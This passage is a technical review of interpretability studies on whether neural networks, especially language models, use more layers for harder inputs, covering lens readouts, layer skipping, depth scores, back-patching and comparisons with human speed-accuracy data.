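| Separate rates and separate intercepts fit about equally well | Extra computation, but whether answers start late or vary more in their timing cannot be decided |
| The hard curve levels off lower, and the interval for the delay includes both zero and delays that matter | More errors, but whether there is also extra computation cannot be decided |
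| Accuracy on hard questions rises and then falls, on held-out questions too | Later layers overturn right answers. The exponential's parameters have no clear meaning |
| A difference in speed appears with d′ but not with proportion correct, or with one readout but not another | Cannot be decided |
| The only evidence is final accuracy, or the layer at which accuracy reaches one fixed level | Cannot be decided |
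| The analysis includes only questions that the model finally got right | Cannot be decided |

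## Whether harder inputs settle at later layers

The main studies of when answers settle measured how late each input's answer appears and checked whether this correlates with some measure of difficulty. They did not fit speed-accuracy curves. The correlation usually holds, but not necessarily because harder inputs need more processing.

### Images that settle late

Baldock and colleagues trained three kinds of image classifier on four sets of small pictures. In one kind, answers settled earliest on average for pictures of clothing, then for house numbers, then for photographs in 10 classes, and latest for photographs in 100 classes. This order matches most people's idea of which sets are harder. But the gap between the two photograph sets may be partly an artefact, because an early readout that is no better than chance agrees with the final answer about one time in 10 with 10 classes but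 only one time in 100 with 100 classes.

They also compared images within each set by training 250 networks, each on a random 90 percent of the images, and recording how each network classified the rest. The networks were right more often about images that settled early, and they agreed with one another about these images even when the majority was wrong. For images that settled late, the answer often depended on which images a network had trained on and on its random starting point. Networks also needed more training to reach a stable answer on these images.

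Late-settling images also had smaller margins between the network's score for its chosen class and its score for the runner-up. For one kind of network, the correlation between settling layer and margin was −0.70.

Small margins could produce late settling without any extra processing. Suppose a 32-layer network has all its evidence about an image after the first layer, and each readout before the last differs from the final answer only by chance, 1 percent of the time for a clear image and 30 percent for an ambiguous one. The clear image will settle at layer 1 about 73 percent of the time, while the ambiguous one will settle in the last five layers about 83 percent of the time. Real readouts flip less often because neighbouring layers share most of their state, but inputs with weak evidence will still tend to settle later, as if the network processed them more slowly.

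Baldock and colleagues tried to change the margins directly by training a network in a way that did not reward large ones. The average margin fell from about 16 to 0.0002, and images of the same class came together only in the last layers. This fits the idea that small margins cause late settling, but the new training also changed the optimization method. Baldock and colleagues acknowledge that many unknown factors may have contributed.

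Networks settle early on some hard images. A bird in flight against a blue sky can look like an aeroplane, and networks that had not trained on such an image usually settled on the wrong class within a few layers. They still had layers left, so these images fit well with the explanation that harder inputs only cause more errors. For another group of images, which included ostriches, early readouts favoured the right class, but later layers replaced it with a wrong one. On the 100 most extreme images of this kind, a readout at layer 4 was right 98 percent of the time and the full network only 25 percent.

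That contrast is less impressive than it looks, because Baldock and colleagues chose the 100 images for settling at late layers when the network had not trained on them but at early layers when it had. An image that settles early when it is in the training set has neighbours of its own class at early layers, so a readout based on neighbours was likely to get it right at layer 4. Finding such images also requires knowing their true labels.

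### The order in which a language model learns

Belrose and colleagues found that examples a language model learns late in training also tend to settle at later layers. They used Pythia 12B, which has 143 evenly spaced training checkpoints. With the tuned lens, the correlation between an example's settling layer and the training step at which its answer became stable was positive on all 11 multiple-choice tasks they list. It ranged from 0.16 on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, to 0.66 on PiQA, a test of physical common sense. The correlation was lower with the logit lens on eight of the 11 tasks.

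Neither measure depends on whether the answer is right. On LogiQA, a four-option test of logic, Pythia got 21 percent of the questions right, slightly worse than guessing, yet the correlation was 0.50. Most of the answers that settled late on this test were wrong, so the correlation can't show that right answers to harder questions settle later. As with the images, a weak preference between options could explain both delays, since further training or another layer can easily overturn it.

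### Chicago before Springfield

Hu and colleagues compared questions that have a tempting wrong answer with questions that don't. They tested 18 language models, three sizes from each of six families, with 124 million to 405 billion parameters, and two image models. Their six domains were:

| Domain | Items with a tempting wrong answer | Other items | Human participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, typed answer | 42 (Illinois: Chicago) | 20 (France: Marseilles) | 56 |
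| Capitals, two options | The same 42 | The same 20 | 41 |
| Animal categories | 6 (whale: fish) | 13 (salmon: mammal) | 108 |
| Gender and occupation | 40 (a carpenter who is somebody's grandmother) | 40 (a carpenter who is somebody's grandfather) | None |
| Syllogisms | 48 whose logic conflicts with common beliefs | 144 | From an earlier study |
| Object recognition | None | Distorted photographs in 16 categories | From an earlier study |

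In the five text domains, time to decision was generally higher for items with a tempting wrong answer. Change of mind, which measures how far a model swings towards the wrong answer before recovering, was also higher for capitals and animals, but not for syllogisms or occupations. Occupations are the best-matched comparison, because the same 40 jobs appear in both conditions. The other domains use different items in each condition, so whales and salmon, for example, may differ in more than how tempting the wrong category is.

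These averages can conceal differences between models that appear in the curves for typed capitals. OLMo-2 13B, a mid-sized model, favoured wrong cities like Chicago in its middle layers and switched to right ones like Springfield later. GPT-2, the smallest, favoured the wrong city throughout, and Llama-3.1 405B, the largest, favoured the right one throughout. When the wrong city was not tempting, all three favoured the right one from the start. GPT-2's curve looks like plain error, while OLMo's seems to fit the extra-computation explanation, since a version of OLMo cut off halfway would answer Chicago.

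Both models count as slow on time to decision, because the measure records GPT-2's failures as answers that arrive at the last layer. This rule also makes the effect of model size harder to interpret. As models got larger, the difference in time to decision between the two kinds of item shrank, and the largest models had the lowest times overall. But larger models also get more capitals right, so their average would fall even if their correct answers arrived no sooner.

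Change of mind was highest in mid-sized models, including on items with no tempting answer. Competition from a famous city can't explain the result on those items, but an early readout that happens to favour the wrong word might.

Their second experiment tested whether measures from across a model's layers predict human behaviour. For each model, Hu and colleagues first predicted people's accuracy, response times, typing or mouse movements from four properties of the final layer, such as the probability of the correct answer. They then added one layer measure and calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well the predictions with and without that measure fit the human data. Many layer measures improved the predictions, even when the baseline came from a middle layer instead of the last. Larger models predicted people better on syllogisms and two-option questions about capitals, but worse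 on the animal task.

Time to decision measures timing but mixes lateness with errors, while change of mind and the sums over all layers measure amounts. The best candidates for measuring timing are the layer at which uncertainty falls most and the layer at which confidence in the correct answer rises most, because neither has a special value for failures. But on questions the model gets wrong, the largest rise in confidence may be noise. The uncertainty measure has the advantage of not referring to the correct answer.

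In the text domains, measures of uncertainty explained more of people's response times and related behaviour than of their accuracy, while measures of confidence explained more of their accuracy. We would expect roughly this pattern if a model's internal measures could separate speed from accuracy. But with images, uncertainty explained more of people's accuracy than of their response times.

The Bayes factors probably overstate the evidence. The regressions allow for differences between people but not between items, even though a model's measures vary only from item to item. The human data on capitals cover only the 42 tempting questions, so although 56 people typed thousands of answers, there are only 42 different values of time to decision. For the animals, the baseline fits 16 coefficients, counting every interaction between its four properties, to 19 animals, so adding one more measure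 can easily seem to help.

### Words with the same final probability

Riccio and Maturo came closer to isolating timing by comparing words that a model gives the same final probability. Suppose two words in a story both end up at 10 percent, but one reaches that value a third of the way through the network and the other only near the end. If people read the second word more slowly, its final probability can't be the reason. The comparison is like one between two speed-accuracy curves that level off at the same height but approach it at different speeds. Without matching final probability, late words might be slow to read simply because they are improbable. Less probable words also tended to resolve later in 79 of the 80 combinations of model and text collection.

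Riccio and Maturo used eight collections of English reading times, with 81,957 usable words in total. Six collections tracked people's eyes as they read, and in the other two, people pressed a key to reveal each word. The ten models came from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. Riccio and Maturo first predicted reading times from each word's length, frequency and final surprisal, the model's uncertainty, the total change in surprisal across layers, and the surprisal at the single best earlier layer. They then added resolution depth, the average position of the changes in surprisal, for the word and the one before it, and tested the predictions on text not used for fitting.

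Words that resolved later took longer to read, and so did the words after them. Including this depth improved the predictions of reading time by 0.26 millinats per word (95 percent interval 0.10 to 0.40, p = 0.001), which is 2 percent of the improvement from final surprisal. A millinat is a thousandth of a natural-log unit, so the improved model gave each reading time a probability about 0.026 percent higher on average. The effect was clearest with GPT-2 on OneStop, a corpus of newspaper articles, where a one-standard-deviation increase in depth lengthened reading by about 1 percent, or a few milliseconds.

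Whether this holds for English reading in general depends on how we average. The pooled figure counts every word equally, so the two corpora that together contain 72 percent of the words dominate it. A random-effects analysis, which treats the eight corpora as a sample of all possible corpora, gives a mean of only 0.07 (p = 0.37).

Small corpora pull that mean down partly because fitting two useless coefficients to n words makes predictions on new text worse by about 1/n nats per word. For the smallest corpus, with 1,305 words, that penalty is 0.77 millinats, three times the pooled gain. To allow for it, Riccio and Maturo compared resolution depth with a version computed from shuffled layers, which adds as many coefficients. Relative to the shuffled version, the gain was positive in seven of the eight corpora, with a random-effects mean of 0.23 (p = 0.016). So the order of the layers seems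 to carry a little information about reading times. However, GPT-2's gain nearly disappears without OneStop, and Pythia's without a corpus of short stories.

They also ran the analysis on four untrained networks to check whether the design of a transformer could produce the effect without learning. The untrained networks gained −0.03, compared with 0.22 for trained ones. But this comparison had to use the logit lens, because tuned lenses exist only for trained models. Most of the logit-lens gain came from the step between the raw token vector and the first layer, and without that step it fell to 0.01. The control is therefore weak evidence about the main result, which depends on changes deeper in the network.

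Using the settling layer in place of resolution depth did not improve the predictions (−0.004, p = 0.52), and neither did using the layer with the largest drop in surprisal. If depth matters for reading times, the usual measures of settling do not detect it.

At equal final surprisal, the late words were shorter and more common than the early ones. In OneStop they were often words such as "and", "in" and "a", which begin a phrase. Riccio and Maturo suggest that such words can be predicted only from the wider context, not from the nearest words. They offer two explanations for the slower reading. These words may require more computation in people as well as in models, or people's expectations may differ from the model's final probabilities. In the second case, the earlier layers help because they improve the estimate of how surprised a person would be.

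The second explanation is hard to dismiss. A word's average surprisal over all the layers gained 0.14 on its own, and adding resolution depth gained only another 0.10 (p = 0.067). The reader's expectation can still vary when the model's final probability is held fixed, and an average of several imperfect estimates of human surprise could well beat any one of them even if nothing takes longer.

### Which layers fit which reading measures

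In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) give evidence that earlier layers can match readers better than the last one. They computed surprisal at every layer of 21 models and tested how well each layer predicted several human measures. Two of these, self-paced reading and the Maze task, used the same stories. In self-paced reading, people press a key to see the next word. In the Maze task, they choose between two possible next words, which takes longer and forces them to process each word more fully. The table shows how much adding surprisal, computed with the logit lens, improved the fit on average.

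| Part of the network | Self-paced reading | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 23.6 | 1.6 |
| Second fifth | 23.8 | 4.3 |
| Third fifth | 21.2 | 8.2 |
| Fourth fifth | 13.4 | 18.2 |
| Last fifth | 7.1 | 31.8 |

Early layers also tended to fit the time people spend looking at a word before moving on, which is about 200 ms. Later layers tended to fit the N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 ms after a word appears. There were exceptions, such as one dataset where the best fit to the N400 came from the first fifth of the network with the logit lens and from the last fifth with the tuned lens.

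Kuribayashi and colleagues matched layers to whole datasets, so their result doesn't show that harder words need more layers. The result doesn't establish that layers correspond to moments in human processing either, because early layers base their predictions more on the immediately preceding words, and quick reading may also depend more on local context.

A 2026 follow-up by Kuribayashi, Warstadt and colleagues bears more directly on difficulty. According to *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (Hayakawa and Saggion, 2026), it found that shallow layers better matched ordinary reading, while deeper layers better matched the trouble people have with difficult syntax. According to Riccio and Maturo, it also found that the change in a model's predictions between its first and last layers helps explain reading times for garden-path sentences. In the garden-path sentence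 "while the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", readers take the deer to be what the man hunted until they reach "ran". The extra-computation explanation would predict this result if people and models both revise a first interpretation.

A measure unrelated to the number of layers also predicts these reading times. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (Barenholtz, 2026) measured how far a model's state at one word departs from its path over the preceding words, all at the same layer. In 95,173 observations of garden-path reading, adding this departure to a baseline that included word frequency improved the predictions (p = 0.0004 at layer 6), while adding final surprisal did not. The fit was better still at the last layer, with a longer stretch of preceding words. An unexpected turn in a sentence can therefore change the model's state in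 a way that predicts slower reading, whether or not the model took more layers to process it.

### When almost everything settles late

A settling measure can separate easy inputs from hard ones only if some inputs settle early, and in recent language models few seem to. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, asked how many layers a model could skip if it stopped as soon as its predictions were close to its final ones. They let the system compare each layer with the final layer in advance, which a real system couldn't do. They then chose the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by no more than 5 percentage points.

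| Model | Layers skipped, exam questions (MMLU) | Layers skipped, school mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama4-Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.26% | 4.48% |

Llama3-8B has 32 layers, so on the exam questions it could skip about one layer for every 17 tokens. Wei and colleagues describe a decline in skipping over successive generations of models, but GPT-OSS, a newer model, skipped more than Llama2. Training seems to affect how early a model settles. As Pythia 12B trained, its middle layers became less like its last, and a version of Qwen3-4B tuned to follow instructions settled later than the untuned version. Wei and colleagues also found that the similarity between a model's state at each layer and its final state changed across the layers in nearly the same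 way for every input.

If every answer settles at layer 31 or 32, easy and hard questions can differ by one layer at most, so a study of settling layers will find almost no effect of difficulty. That result wouldn't support the view that harder inputs only lead to more errors, because the measure could not have detected a delay.

The late settling may come partly from the readout, since Wei and colleagues read intermediate states the way the logit lens does, and the logit lens often finds answers later than SimLens. The criterion for settling was also strict, since a model may favour Springfield over Chicago from layer 18 onwards while its probabilities for thousands of other tokens are still shifting. The near-identical course of the states doesn't rule out such differences either, because only a small part of the state may distinguish the two cities.

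For recent models, then, it makes more sense to compare the candidate answers at each layer, using a readout that still works when the format changes, than to wait for the top token to stop changing.

### What human times can tell us about a model

Hu and colleagues conclude from their correlations only that similar properties of an input may help or hinder processing in people and models. That can be true even if the causes differ. If Chicago's fame made people more careful and biased the model's early readouts, the human times and the model's layers would correlate across states even if people and the model processed the question in different ways.

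The human data are also ambiguous, because people in most of these studies chose when to answer or move on. For example, a layer measure that predicted how long people spend on metaphors would seem to measure processing time, even though deadline experiments found that metaphors only cause more errors.

The settling layer did not help predict reading times, but that also proves little. It might still accurately describe when a model reaches its answer, since the words that settle at later layers need not be the ones people read slowly.

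Deadline experiments would provide a better standard. In those experiments, people's curves show a delay for "some elephants are mammals" on its pragmatic reading but only a lower final level for metaphors. If a model's curves across layers showed the same pattern, it would be much harder to attribute the resemblance to word frequency or caution. None of the studies above made that comparison. Riccio and Maturo propose a different test, varying how much computation a prediction needs while keeping its probability the same, to see whether people slow down.

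## Whether harder inputs make more layers matter

Suppose Paris becomes a model's top answer to one question at layer 20, and Springfield becomes its top answer to a question about Illinois at layer 28. The hidden state may already have contained everything needed for Springfield by layer 20, and layers 21 to 28 may only have strengthened that information or put it in a format the lens can read. Only interventions can show which layers the answer depends on.

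### Skipping layers and erasing states

Csordás and colleagues intervened mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. In their simplest experiment, they run a prompt normally, then run it again without layer s, so that the next layer receives the state layer s would have received. A later layer l that builds on the work of layer s should now add something different. They measure the difference as

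change = ‖c(l) − c′(l)‖ / ‖c(l)‖

where c(l) is the vector layer l adds in the normal run, c′(l) is what it adds in the altered run, and the bars denote a vector's length. They take the largest change over all tokens and prompts, because a model might need some late layers only occasionally.

When Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer in the second half of the network, it had little effect on what later layers added, but it affected the prediction of the next token about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. They also tried skipping a layer only for the tokens up to some point in the text and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the second half then had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. They conclude that the first half combines information and the second half mostly adjusts the probabilities of the next token. A late layer can therefore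 matter to an answer without adding a step of reasoning. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in protein models, although in one of them, ESM3, the earliest layers had the weakest effects.

State erasure shows how deep into the model the answer still depends on a particular token's state. The experimenter replaces that state at one layer with an average state from many other texts. If erasing "Illinois" at layer 10 changes the answer but erasing it at layer 20 does not, then by layer 20 the model has already copied the information it uses from "Illinois" into other tokens' states.

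When Csordás and colleagues erased states in Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens in a chained arithmetic question mattered until about the middle of the network. Integrated gradients, which estimate each state's influence from how sensitive the answer is to changes in it, gave the same result. The numbers for the last operation should have mattered for longest, because the model can't use them until it has the earlier results. Results were less clear for a two-hop question, where one fact is needed to look up another, but the second half of the network again contributed little.

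### The depth score

To compare many questions, Csordás and colleagues calculate a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance:

d = Σ l × e(l) / Σ e(l)

Here e(l) is how much skipping layer l affects later tokens, measured either in what later layers add or in the output probabilities. If the four layers of a small network have effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is (4 + 6 + 6 + 4)/10, or 2.0. If harder questions raise the last layer's effect from 1 to 6, the score becomes 40/15, or about 2.7.

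They calculated the score for MATH, a collection of mathematics problems graded by difficulty, and MQuAKE, a set of questions that require chaining two or more facts. With 20 random examples at each level, the score did not rise with difficulty on MATH or with the number of facts on MQuAKE for Llama 3.1 8B and 70B or three Qwen 3 models. The published version adds OLMo 2 models and also finds no evidence that models use more depth to combine intermediate results when a question requires more facts.

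However, the samples are small. Most of the main analyses use ten GSM8K problems, and a modest shift could easily go undetected with 20 examples per level. Taking the largest effect also makes the levels harder to compare, because one demanding token in an easy problem can make a late layer look important for the whole easy level.

The score also measures the centre of the layers a model uses, not their number. In this invented example, 1 means that a layer matters and 0 that it doesn't:

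| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Depth score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Hard question, work ends later | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Hard question, work starts earlier | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Hard question, work starts earlier and ends later | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |

The last question depends on twice as many layers as the easy one but has the same score.

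Answers with several tokens create another complication, because a model that writes out the steps of a hard problem can spread the work over more tokens without using more layers for any of them.

The models also differ in ways the depth score doesn't measure. Qwen 3 32B's score was as flat as the others', but its early layers make little use of one another's output for preceding tokens, and the model starts to combine information across tokens only around layer 40.

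### Effective depth on easy and hard tasks

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, tested 12 models from the Qwen 2.5 family and its offshoots on HellaSwag (everyday common sense), GSM8K (school mathematics) and AIME24 (a mathematics contest for high-school students). They used several methods to estimate "effective depth", the point where a model stops composing new features and starts refining its prediction. One estimate is the layer where updates to the state switch, on average, from erasing what is there to strengthening it. Another is the layer where the distance between the logit lens's prediction and the final prediction falls below half its maximum. The table gives both estimates for the four models tuned to follow instructions.

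| Model size | Total layers | Erasing to strengthening: HellaSwag, GSM8K, AIME24 | Half the distance to the final prediction: HellaSwag, GSM8K, AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 16, 20, 19 | 21, 22, 23 |
| 7B | 28 | 17, 20, 18 | 25, 25, 25 |
| 14B | 48 | 27, 32, 30 | 40, 41, 42 |
| 32B | 64 | 43, 46, 43 | 60, 58, 58 |

Hu, Zhou and Zhang conclude that models don't use more layers for harder problems, but their results differ slightly between common sense and mathematics. By the first measure, the switch came later on AIME24 than on HellaSwag in seven of the 12 models and earlier in none. Between the two mathematics tasks, it came later on the harder one in three models and earlier in four. The kind of task may therefore matter more than its difficulty. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025), which tested models with layers removed, also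 found that shallow layers mattered most for retrieval, while middle and deep layers were essential for reasoning.

Neither measure in the table is an intervention, and both can be erratic. For one 1.5B model, the second measure gives an effective depth of 20 on HellaSwag, 1 on GSM8K and 24 on AIME24. Hu, Zhou and Zhang acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

### Longer family stories

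Curth and colleagues suspected that such studies had missed an effect because they defined difficulty loosely and averaged over many tokens. In their own stories about families, only the number of relations varies, from two to ten, and the answer is always a single token, such as "daughter". They tested models with up to 14 billion parameters on 100 stories of each length.

In most of the smaller models, logit-lens accuracy began to rise at the same layer for short and long stories, and it rose at similar rates but reached different levels. This is the pattern expected if harder inputs only cause more errors, although these models did badly on stories of every length. In four of the larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones.

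Curth and colleagues also intervened on the model with causal patching. They changed one relation in a story, such as "brother" to "father", and ran the altered story with one token's state at one layer copied from the original run. If copying the final token's state restores the original answer, that token already contains everything the answer needs from the changed word. If copying the changed word's own state restores it, other tokens have not yet taken everything they need from that word.

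In longer stories, information left the changed word at earlier layers. It also reached the final token earlier on average, but not when the relations were more varied. General-purpose models thus seemed to use more layers for longer stories by starting sooner rather than finishing later, and the depth score could miss this or even fall. But longer stories also contain more words, which may be why the models started sooner. Short stories padded with irrelevant sentences would test this.

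The effect was clearer after Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task. The models combined information over more layers for longer stories, starting earlier and finishing later. When the training changed all the weights, correct answers to longer stories also appeared at later layers, but the models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in training. A lighter method that adjusted only the attention parts preserved general language ability and performance on those longer stories, but correct answers then appeared at about the same layers for every length.

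### Predictable words and early answers

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, claim that models use depth according to complexity. With the tuned lens, they found that the first token of an answer such as "New York City" appears at a later layer than the rest, and that words like "the" and "of" appear earlier than nouns and verbs. The easier tokens here are mostly the more predictable ones, since "York" is easy to guess once the model has written "New".

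Common words may also appear early partly because early readouts are biased towards frequent words. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75 percent of the lens's top predictions, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions.

In an intervention on multiple-choice questions, Gupta and colleagues copied the state at the answer position from a sentiment question into an exam question at the same layer. When they did this at an early layer, Pythia-6.9B still answered A, B, C or D, but at a late layer it answered "positive" or "negative". This is good evidence that the model identifies the possible answers before choosing among them, but the experiment did not test whether harder questions take more steps.

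The table compares the studies.

| Study | What makes an input harder | Measure | Result for harder inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Csordás and colleagues | Higher difficulty level or more hops | Depth score | No increase |
| Hu, Zhou and Zhang | Mathematics instead of common sense | Layer where refinement begins | Little change |
| Curth and colleagues, general-purpose models | More family relations | Logit lens and causal patching | Later answers in some larger models, earlier mixing of information in most |
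| Curth and colleagues, all weights trained on the task | More family relations | Logit lens and causal patching | Later answers and more layers spent mixing information |
| Gupta and colleagues | Less predictable tokens | Tuned lens | Later answers |

Llama 3.1 8B appears in both the first and third rows, so a difference between models can't fully explain why the results in those rows differ. The depth score pools many tokens and can miss cases where the range of layers widens. The logit lens can detect a shift at a single token, but it can't show whether the extra layers did any reasoning.

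### When the first fact arrives too late

Two-hop questions can show more directly how a model runs out of suitable layers. To complete "the spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to retrieve John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran, Gottesman and colleagues built 82,020 such queries and removed those a model could answer from only part of the wording. They then compared the queries each model answered correctly with those it got wrong despite answering both single-fact questions correctly. Not knowing one of the facts can't explain those errors.

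They detected John Lennon with a method from *Patchscopes* (2024), which inserts a state into another prompt that leads the model to name and describe whatever the state represents. Their other test, back-patching, copies a state from a later layer to an earlier one during a second run of the same query. The model then continues from there, so the information goes through some layers again. The back-patching figures below are for the last token of the query.

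| Model | Total layers | Mean layer where the first fact appears, correct answers | Same, wrong answers | Wrong answers that some back-patch corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 62% |

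Biran and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes retrieves the first fact only after the layers that store the second. The second fact would then be in the network, but in layers the computation has already passed. In the *Patchscopes* paper's own two-hop experiment, which used 46 queries, inserting the first answer worked best at layers 6 to 16 and poorly at late layers. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model had already processed the second relation by the late layers.

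The delay is clearest in LLaMA 3 8B, where the readout found the first fact in 46 percent of cases for both right and wrong answers. But in two of the six models, the first fact appeared slightly earlier on the failures. In one of these, Pythia 6.9B, at least one back-patch still corrected the answer in 56 percent of failures, so a late first fact can't be the only cause.

Biran and colleagues also report that on failed queries, information generally moved to the last token earlier, perhaps before it was ready. That comparison is biased because one of their tests, which blocks the connection carrying this information and looks for an effect, used a looser criterion for failed queries. The effect had to be a wrong answer for correct queries, but any change in the text counted for failed ones, which is easier to produce and so likely to show up at earlier layers.

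The back-patching rates are upper limits, because a query counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. If each had an independent 0.1 percent chance of producing the right answer, luck alone would correct 39 percent of the failures. Real pairs are far from independent, and in LLaMA 2 13B the successes clustered in particular regions of the network, which luck alone would not produce. Choosing one pair on half of the queries and testing it on the other half would show how much of the improvement is real. Biran and colleagues say back-patching is not yet a practical way to answer questions, because only some pairs work.

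### Needing more layers and using them

Both the more-errors explanation and one version of the extra-computation explanation predict that accuracy will fall on harder inputs while depth use stays constant. In that version, the model needs more steps but can't carry them out. The depth score measures the depth a model uses, not the depth a problem needs. For example, a model that always combines information in its first 40 layers and adjusts probabilities in the next 40 could have the same score on a chain it completes and on a longer chain it can't complete.

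Such a model could run out of useful layers long before the last one. Its accuracy on the harder chain might stay flat over the second half of the network, suggesting that it had finished. Adding more layers like the early ones might help, though adding more that adjust probabilities would not.

A transformer's design doesn't rule out adaptive scheduling. Each layer responds to the state it receives, so an unfinished result can in principle trigger another step. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) reports that deep transformers trained on suitable tasks learn to use one layer's result to determine what the next layer searches for, and that altering the intermediate states changes those later searches. But each layer has its own weights, so a later layer may not be able to perform the step that is needed. If layer 10 can look up a spouse and layer 30 can't, a model that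 identifies the performer at layer 25 has no easy way to then find the performer's spouse.

Training seems to influence whether models learn such schedules. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers on arithmetic from scratch, later steps of a calculation did use deeper layers, although the researchers judged this from four examples. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic seemed to have the same effect on the aggregate measure, but in the examples they examined, the changes were mostly at the last one or two tokens before the answer. According to *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, models that gain layers gradually during training use their depth more effectively.

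Curth and colleagues suggest that general-purpose models have less freedom to adjust how many layers they use to an input's difficulty, because they need some layers for ordinary language, such as the early ones that assemble tokens into words. This fits their finding that the models that made this adjustment most clearly had lost their general language ability.

A better test would compare only correct answers. If harder questions only cause more errors, correct answers should depend on the same layers whether the question is easy or hard. Csordás and colleagues chose their examples at random, so wrong answers can hide a difference among the correct ones. Suppose correct answers to hard questions have a depth score of 50, while failures and easy questions score 40. If the model solves a fifth of the hard questions, the hard questions average only 42 overall.

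Even that comparison would miss a need for more computation that shows up only when the model is given extra steps. In some of the two-hop failures that back-patching corrected, the model probably needed another pass through its early layers, and a depth score computed from the original run would not have shown this.

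## Networks that can stop early or repeat steps

In some of the two-hop failures that back-patching corrected, the model seems to have needed to go through its early layers again. An ordinary transformer can't do that, but other networks can run more or fewer steps on the same input. Most learn in training to answer after any of several steps, so an experimenter can stop the network early and read its answer without a lens to decode the state.

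| Design | What one more step does | What decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Trained early exits | Runs further layers, up to the next exit head | The experimenter, or a confidence threshold |
| Cascaded network | Updates every block of layers at once, while later blocks still have incomplete input | The experimenter, or a confidence threshold |
| Recurrent vision network | Runs the same layers again, each with its own previous state as extra input | The experimenter, or a confidence threshold |
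| Noisy sampling | Runs the whole network again with slightly different weights and adds the result to a total | A threshold on the total |
| Recurrent-depth language model | Runs the same layers again on the hidden state | The experimenter, a test of whether predictions have stopped changing, or a learned halting unit |

Ordinary language models can also stop early, but recent ones settle so late that they would skip very few layers.

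### Deadlines for image classifiers

Vision researchers have come closest to copying the procedure used with people. In *Anytime Prediction as a Model of Human Reaction Time*, Kumbhar, Sizikova and colleagues (2020) used MSDNet, an image classifier, with seven early exits. The network sorted small grey photographs into ten classes, and random noise made some of the photographs harder. Five people did the same task, answering at a beep 200, 400, 600, 800 or 1,000 ms after the photograph appeared. Accuracy generally rose with time and fell with noise for both the network and the people, and Kumbhar and colleagues concluded that their speed-accuracy trade-offs were very similar.

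The evidence for this similarity is thin. To compare the curves, they converted time into arithmetic:

millions of operations = (11/600) × (milliseconds − 400)

Kumbhar and colleagues chose both the 11/600 and the 400 by eye to make the curves line up. On this scale the seven exits fall between about 590 and 1,070 ms, so only three of the five beeps fall in that range. The human curves came from one person, and the network needed far more noise than that person before its accuracy fell into the same range. They had also altered MSDNet to make its early layers less accurate, which would help its accuracy climb gradually.

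SATBench, the 2022 benchmark by Subramanian and colleagues, repeated the comparison on a larger scale. They recruited 193 people online and discarded 45 who missed the beep too often, leaving 148. The eight conditions were colour, greyscale, three levels of noise and three levels of blur. The four networks were two early-exit networks (MSDNet and SCAN), a recurrent network and a cascaded network called CNet.

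Subramanian and colleagues compared the networks with people on three measures. Curve-fit error is the typical gap between a network's accuracy and a person's at the five time points. Category-wise correlation uses separate curves for each of the 16 categories, such as bears and ovens, to measure whether networks and people do well on the same ones. The third measure is the steepness of the curves. CNet had a very low curve-fit error and was the only network with a category-wise correlation above 0.5, so the researchers called cascaded networks a promising model of human reaction time.

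The journal version, *Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks* (Subramanian, Price and colleagues, 2025), adds that the recurrent network did worst, although vision researchers often favour such networks. CNet matched human accuracy on clean images, but with noise or blur its peak accuracy fell to as little as 20 percent of what people achieved without a deadline, while people's peak accuracy never fell below 40 percent of that level.

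CNet's success may come more from its training than from its cascade. A version without the cascade, which gives an answer after each block of layers, also matched people well. In both versions, only the last step has to match the true label, while each earlier step learns to predict a weighted mix of the later steps' targets. This training, which none of the other networks had, tolerates more errors in early answers, so accuracy rises gradually. A network's accuracy curve can therefore resemble people's because its designers trained it to improve gradually, whether or not people improve for the same reason.

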